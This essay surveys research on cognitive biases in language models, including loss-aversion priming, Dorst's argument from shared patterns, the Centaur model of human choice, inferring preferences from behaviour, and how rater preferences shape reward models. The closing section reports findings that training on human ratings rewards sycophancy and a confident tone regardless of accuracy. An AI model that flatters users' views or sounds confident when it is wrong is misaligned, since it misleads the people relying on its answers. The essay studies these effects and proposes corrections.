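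Finally, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models abstracts of real papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains with no abstract, and 1.79 times as heavily after one that reported strong loss aversion in people. At 1.79, it would refuse a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4, although the bet gains $1 on average. They conclude that papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies in models.

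This last result has a simpler explanation. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, an instruction that was missing from the sessions without an abstract and is close to asking what the participants would have done. The experiments show that models readily copy behaviour they have just read about, but because none involved training, they don't show that models acquired their usual habits this way. The copying was also easy to reduce. When GPT-4o judged all the bets together instead of one at a time, the behaviour it had read about affected its answers only where gains and losses were equal.

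### The argument from shared patterns

Like Thorstad, Dorst treats a pattern's appearance in both people and models as evidence that it is rational. In *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* (2023), he asked GPT-4 which of two American cities of similar size was larger. It was 73.3% confident on average but right only 52.9% of the time. When it made up 500 coin flips, it switched between heads and tails 60.8% of the time, close to the human rate. He also had it judge whether a bag held mostly red or mostly green marbles. After ten draws of each colour, its confidence that the bag was mostly red should have been 50%, but it was 61.5% when the early draws were mainly red and 35% when they were mainly green.

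Dorst cautiously concludes that a system built to work with probabilities can still make these errors, so the errors don't prove that the human mind works in some other way. His more radical conclusion is that they may be signs of good reasoning.

The radical conclusion depends on how independent GPT-4 is of us. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human pattern is equally likely to be rational or a mistake. An independent reasoner would have an 80% chance of showing the pattern if the pattern is rational and a 10% chance if it is a mistake. Finding the pattern in such a reasoner should raise our credence that it is rational from 50% to 89%. But a model that learned from our writing might have a 60% chance of showing the pattern even if it is a mistake. If the model's chance of showing a rational pattern is still 80%, finding the pattern there should raise our credence only to 57%.

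Dorst replied that a model that merely copied us would be about as clever as the average internet user, while GPT-4 did far better on difficult exams. Commenters on the post answered that a language model predicts the kind of writer the context suggests rather than an average person, so it could imitate a good lawyer on a law exam and an ordinary person making up coin flips. Dorst then asked why GPT-4 had learned the right answers to exam questions but not to the Linda problem, when its training text contained both.

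His own test suggests an answer. GPT-4 recognised the Linda problem in nearly its original wording and answered it correctly, but made the error when he changed the story slightly. It seems to have learned the answer to a famous question without learning to apply the principle elsewhere. If a preference for informative guesses had led it to the usual human answer, it should have given that answer to the original wording too.

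Dorst also wanted to know whether more advanced models would behave the same way. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic tests. This counts against the radical conclusion, because if the errors were signs of good reasoning, we would expect better reasoners to keep making them. But developers rewarded those models for textbook answers, so their agreement with the textbook isn't independent evidence that the textbook is right. Foster found that newer models still switch between outcomes too often when they make up random sequences.

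Language models' biases have never fully matched people's. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on tasks from psychology and found that they reasoned irrationally, but not in the way people do. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that models amplify human biases about people and groups, and that this gets worse in newer generations.

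### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Itzhak and colleagues write that it would be better to pretrain the same model on different bodies of text and then fine-tune every copy identically, but they consider this experiment too expensive. For simple patterns such as the gambler's fallacy, a researcher could do something similar with four small networks trained on no human writing.

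Four networks would each learn to predict the next outcome in a sequence. Some would train on sequences that people had made up, which switch too often, and others on outcomes of real processes that tend to switch or to continue. The researcher would then test all four on a fair coin. If models copy us, they should show the gambler's fallacy after training on the human sequences, but if Dorst is right, uncertainty about the process should be enough to produce it.

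| Training sequences | Prediction if models copy people | Prediction if Dorst is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins only | No fallacy | No fallacy |
| Fair coins and human inventions | Fallacy | No fallacy |
| Fair, switchy and sticky processes | No fallacy | Fallacy |
| All of these | Fallacy | Fallacy |

Both explanations could be right, in which case the fallacy would appear in the last three rows. A result that clearly supported Dorst's explanation would show only that the pattern is a good response to that mixture of processes. Researchers would still have to find out whether people encounter a similar mixture.

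### Centaur

Some researchers want a model to copy people, errors included. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only newly added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. The only training goal was to predict what people chose.

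The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, using log loss (natural logarithms), where lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised models from psychology 0.56. These scores mean that the models typically gave the choices people made probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also predicted people better than Llama did when an experiment had a new cover story or an extra option, and on logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training.

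Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses the same option 50 times, then changes to another and chooses it 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the program generates its own choices by the same rule, it will never change options as the person did.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. They had it play a game in which one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds reversed halfway through. People notice the change after several tries and switch. Centaur switched less clearly than the original Llama did, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not reproduce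 this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved like people in the second task, but they compared average scores and estimates of how much it explored, while Namazova and colleagues followed its choices from one turn to the next.

Other critics suspect that Centaur ignores the experiments and relies on regularities in people's answers. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. Its predictions were less accurate than with the real instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but a person told to always answer J would have done so every time if they followed the instruction.

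Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, offer a partial defence. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then hid what participants had seen and what had happened after each choice. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them predicting worse than chance, so a person's earlier choices were not enough to predict the next one. The results also cast doubt on the need for such a large model. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. Larger models were clearly better only on new kinds of experiment.

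Good predictions don't show that Centaur thinks as people do. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that the model could recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people choose. Oh and Gobet accept that the same is true of their own models. They suggest using these models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists know how much a theory still has to explain.

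### Simulators and advisers

A model that simulates people should reproduce what they do, whether or not it is rational, so training it to avoid biases can make it inaccurate. Suppose a government is deciding whether to enrol workers in a pension automatically, and that 90% would stay in if enrolled but only 60% would sign up themselves. A simulator trained to ignore defaults might predict 75% in both cases, and the government would wrongly conclude that automatic enrolment makes no difference.

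Ordinary assistants have been moving away from this goal. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of experiments, called Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. Models with only pretraining predicted these responses better than versions trained further as assistants. The difference was small but grew across generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the heuristics that models learn from human text.

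Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama by 0.28 standard deviations, even on tasks that were not in its training data. Prompting can also help a little. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that models told to act like humans reproduced human biases accurately, but mostly not how those biases change when people have a lot to think about. In the Psych-201 study, telling a model someone's age, nationality and education barely improved its predictions of that person's choices.

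A model that advises people has no reason to make these errors, but it needs to be able to predict them. A model that helps a doctor explain an operation should give the same recommendation whether the doctor quotes survival or death rates, and should warn the doctor that patients may respond differently to the two. Developers can train a model both to predict the patient's choice and to recommend a better one, if the training keeps the two tasks separate.

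### Inferring what someone wants

An adviser also has to work out what its user wants, often from what the user has chosen before. Suppose a woman's office offers free soup or salad, and she takes the soup on 70% of days. The standard noisy-choice model assumes that people usually choose the option they value more but sometimes slip, and that slips are rarer when the difference is large:

P(soup) = e^(β × value of soup) / (e^(β × value of soup) + e^(β × value of salad))

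The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably she chooses what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the better option. Rearranging the formula gives

value of soup − value of salad = ln(0.7/0.3) / β = 0.85 / β

If we measure value in dollars, she values soup 85 cents more than salad if β is 1, and $1.69 more if β is 0.5. When soup costs $1.20 more than salad, an assistant ordering her lunch should choose salad in the first case and soup in the second, although her past choices are the same in both.

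The model can also be wrong about which choices are mistakes. She may prefer soup on cold days and salad on warm ones. An assistant that treats the salads as mistakes and orders soup every day would then override a sensible choice 30% of the time.

The opposite error is to treat a mistake as a preference. Suppose she barely reads the menu and tends to take whatever comes first, which happens to be soup. The assistant concludes that she likes soup and keeps listing it first. She keeps choosing it, which seems to confirm the conclusion.

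Changing the order of the menu would help reveal this. If she takes the salad on 70% of days when it comes first, the order explains everything. If she instead takes the soup and salad equally often, then with β at 1, the order accounts for half of the original 85 cents and her taste for soup for the other half.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Even this test assumes that she doesn't care about the order for its own sake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how she turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

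If the woman always takes the first item on the menu, for example, she may want a tasty lunch but choose carelessly. She may want the first item, whatever it is, and choose perfectly. Or she may want to avoid the first item and get it wrong every time. All three explanations predict the same choices on every possible menu, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of these explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Once we have described what someone does, we need to add very little to say that she wants to do exactly that. A realistic explanation has to describe both her wants and her particular mistakes, so it will probably be more complicated.

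Researchers therefore have to add assumptions from elsewhere. They can, for example, use choices where we can be confident what the person wants. If the woman takes $10 over $9 90% of the time, and we assume that she wants more money, then β is ln 9, or about 2.2. Her taste for soup is then worth only 39 cents. This also assumes that she is as careful about lunch as about money, which she may not be.

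Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn people's systematic mistakes from the behaviour of simulated people. This could work better than assuming the wrong kind of mistake, but the approximate method needed to learn how people plan lost more accuracy than learning their biases gained. They recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases. The list of biases then needs to be right, because an assistant whose designers wrongly classify caution as a bias will discount its user's cautious choices.

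An assistant can also ask her what she wants for lunch. Her answer is itself behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she usually knows what she wants and says so, which is safe to assume about lunch.

### How models interpret our choices

Language models' predictions reflect assumptions about human rationality that nobody chose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large record of people's choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average payoff more often than they really do. We tend to make the same assumption about each other, and the models' inferences from people's choices were similar to ours.

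In the lunch example, an assistant that sets β at 2 when it should be 1 will estimate that the woman values soup only 42 cents more than salad, when she values it 85 cents more. It will also give too much weight to any single choice, because it underestimates how often she slips.

Yechiam and Tarabeih report what looks like a cruder mistake. In a second experiment with their invented currencies, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas. Anyone who thought the currencies equal would choose the larger amount, so the researchers considered these choices uninformative. GPT-4o nevertheless concluded in every session that people preferred Tenits, and both models then favoured Tenits themselves.

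But GPT-4o was also told that people tend to treat the two currencies differently. Given that, the choices are fairly strong evidence that people prefer Tenits, because they rule out any preference for Tanas of more than about 1.5%. If people are equally likely to favour either currency, by any amount up to 15%, the choices rule out nine tenths of the possible preferences for Tanas and none of those for Tenits. The probability that people prefer Tenits then rises from 50% to 91%. GPT-4o's conclusion about people was therefore reasonable, though GPT-4o should not have been certain of it.

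### What raters pass on

Developers infer preferences on a much larger scale when they train models on human ratings. Typically, raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The reward model usually relies on the noisy-choice formula with β fixed at 1. It therefore gives higher scores to whatever raters tend to choose, whether or not they have good reasons.

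Raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident and answers that agree with the user. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in an answer when its tone was assertive. It also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people whose ratings developers use for training were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

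It may be reasonable to prefer confident answers when they come from people. Someone who speaks confidently and turns out to be wrong loses credibility, so most people are more careful about what they say confidently. A model faces no such penalty unless its training imposes one. When developers reward a confident tone, that tone becomes even weaker evidence that the model knows the answer.

The harm is greatest on questions that raters can't check. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters choose the more confident one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to add ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for confidence. If raters recognise a correct answer 65% of the time, being correct adds 0.62, and a hedged correct answer scores higher than a confident wrong one. On harder questions, where they recognise it only 55% of the time, being correct adds 0.20, and the confident wrong answer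 scores higher.

Calibration rewards can correct this when developers know the right answers. They don't have an answer key for most essays or personal advice, but they can ask raters to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in tone. If raters prefer the confident version 60% of the time, developers can subtract 0.41 from the reward for confident answers. This assumes that a confident tone, like the order of the menu, has no value of its own, which is fair for medical advice but probably not for a speech.
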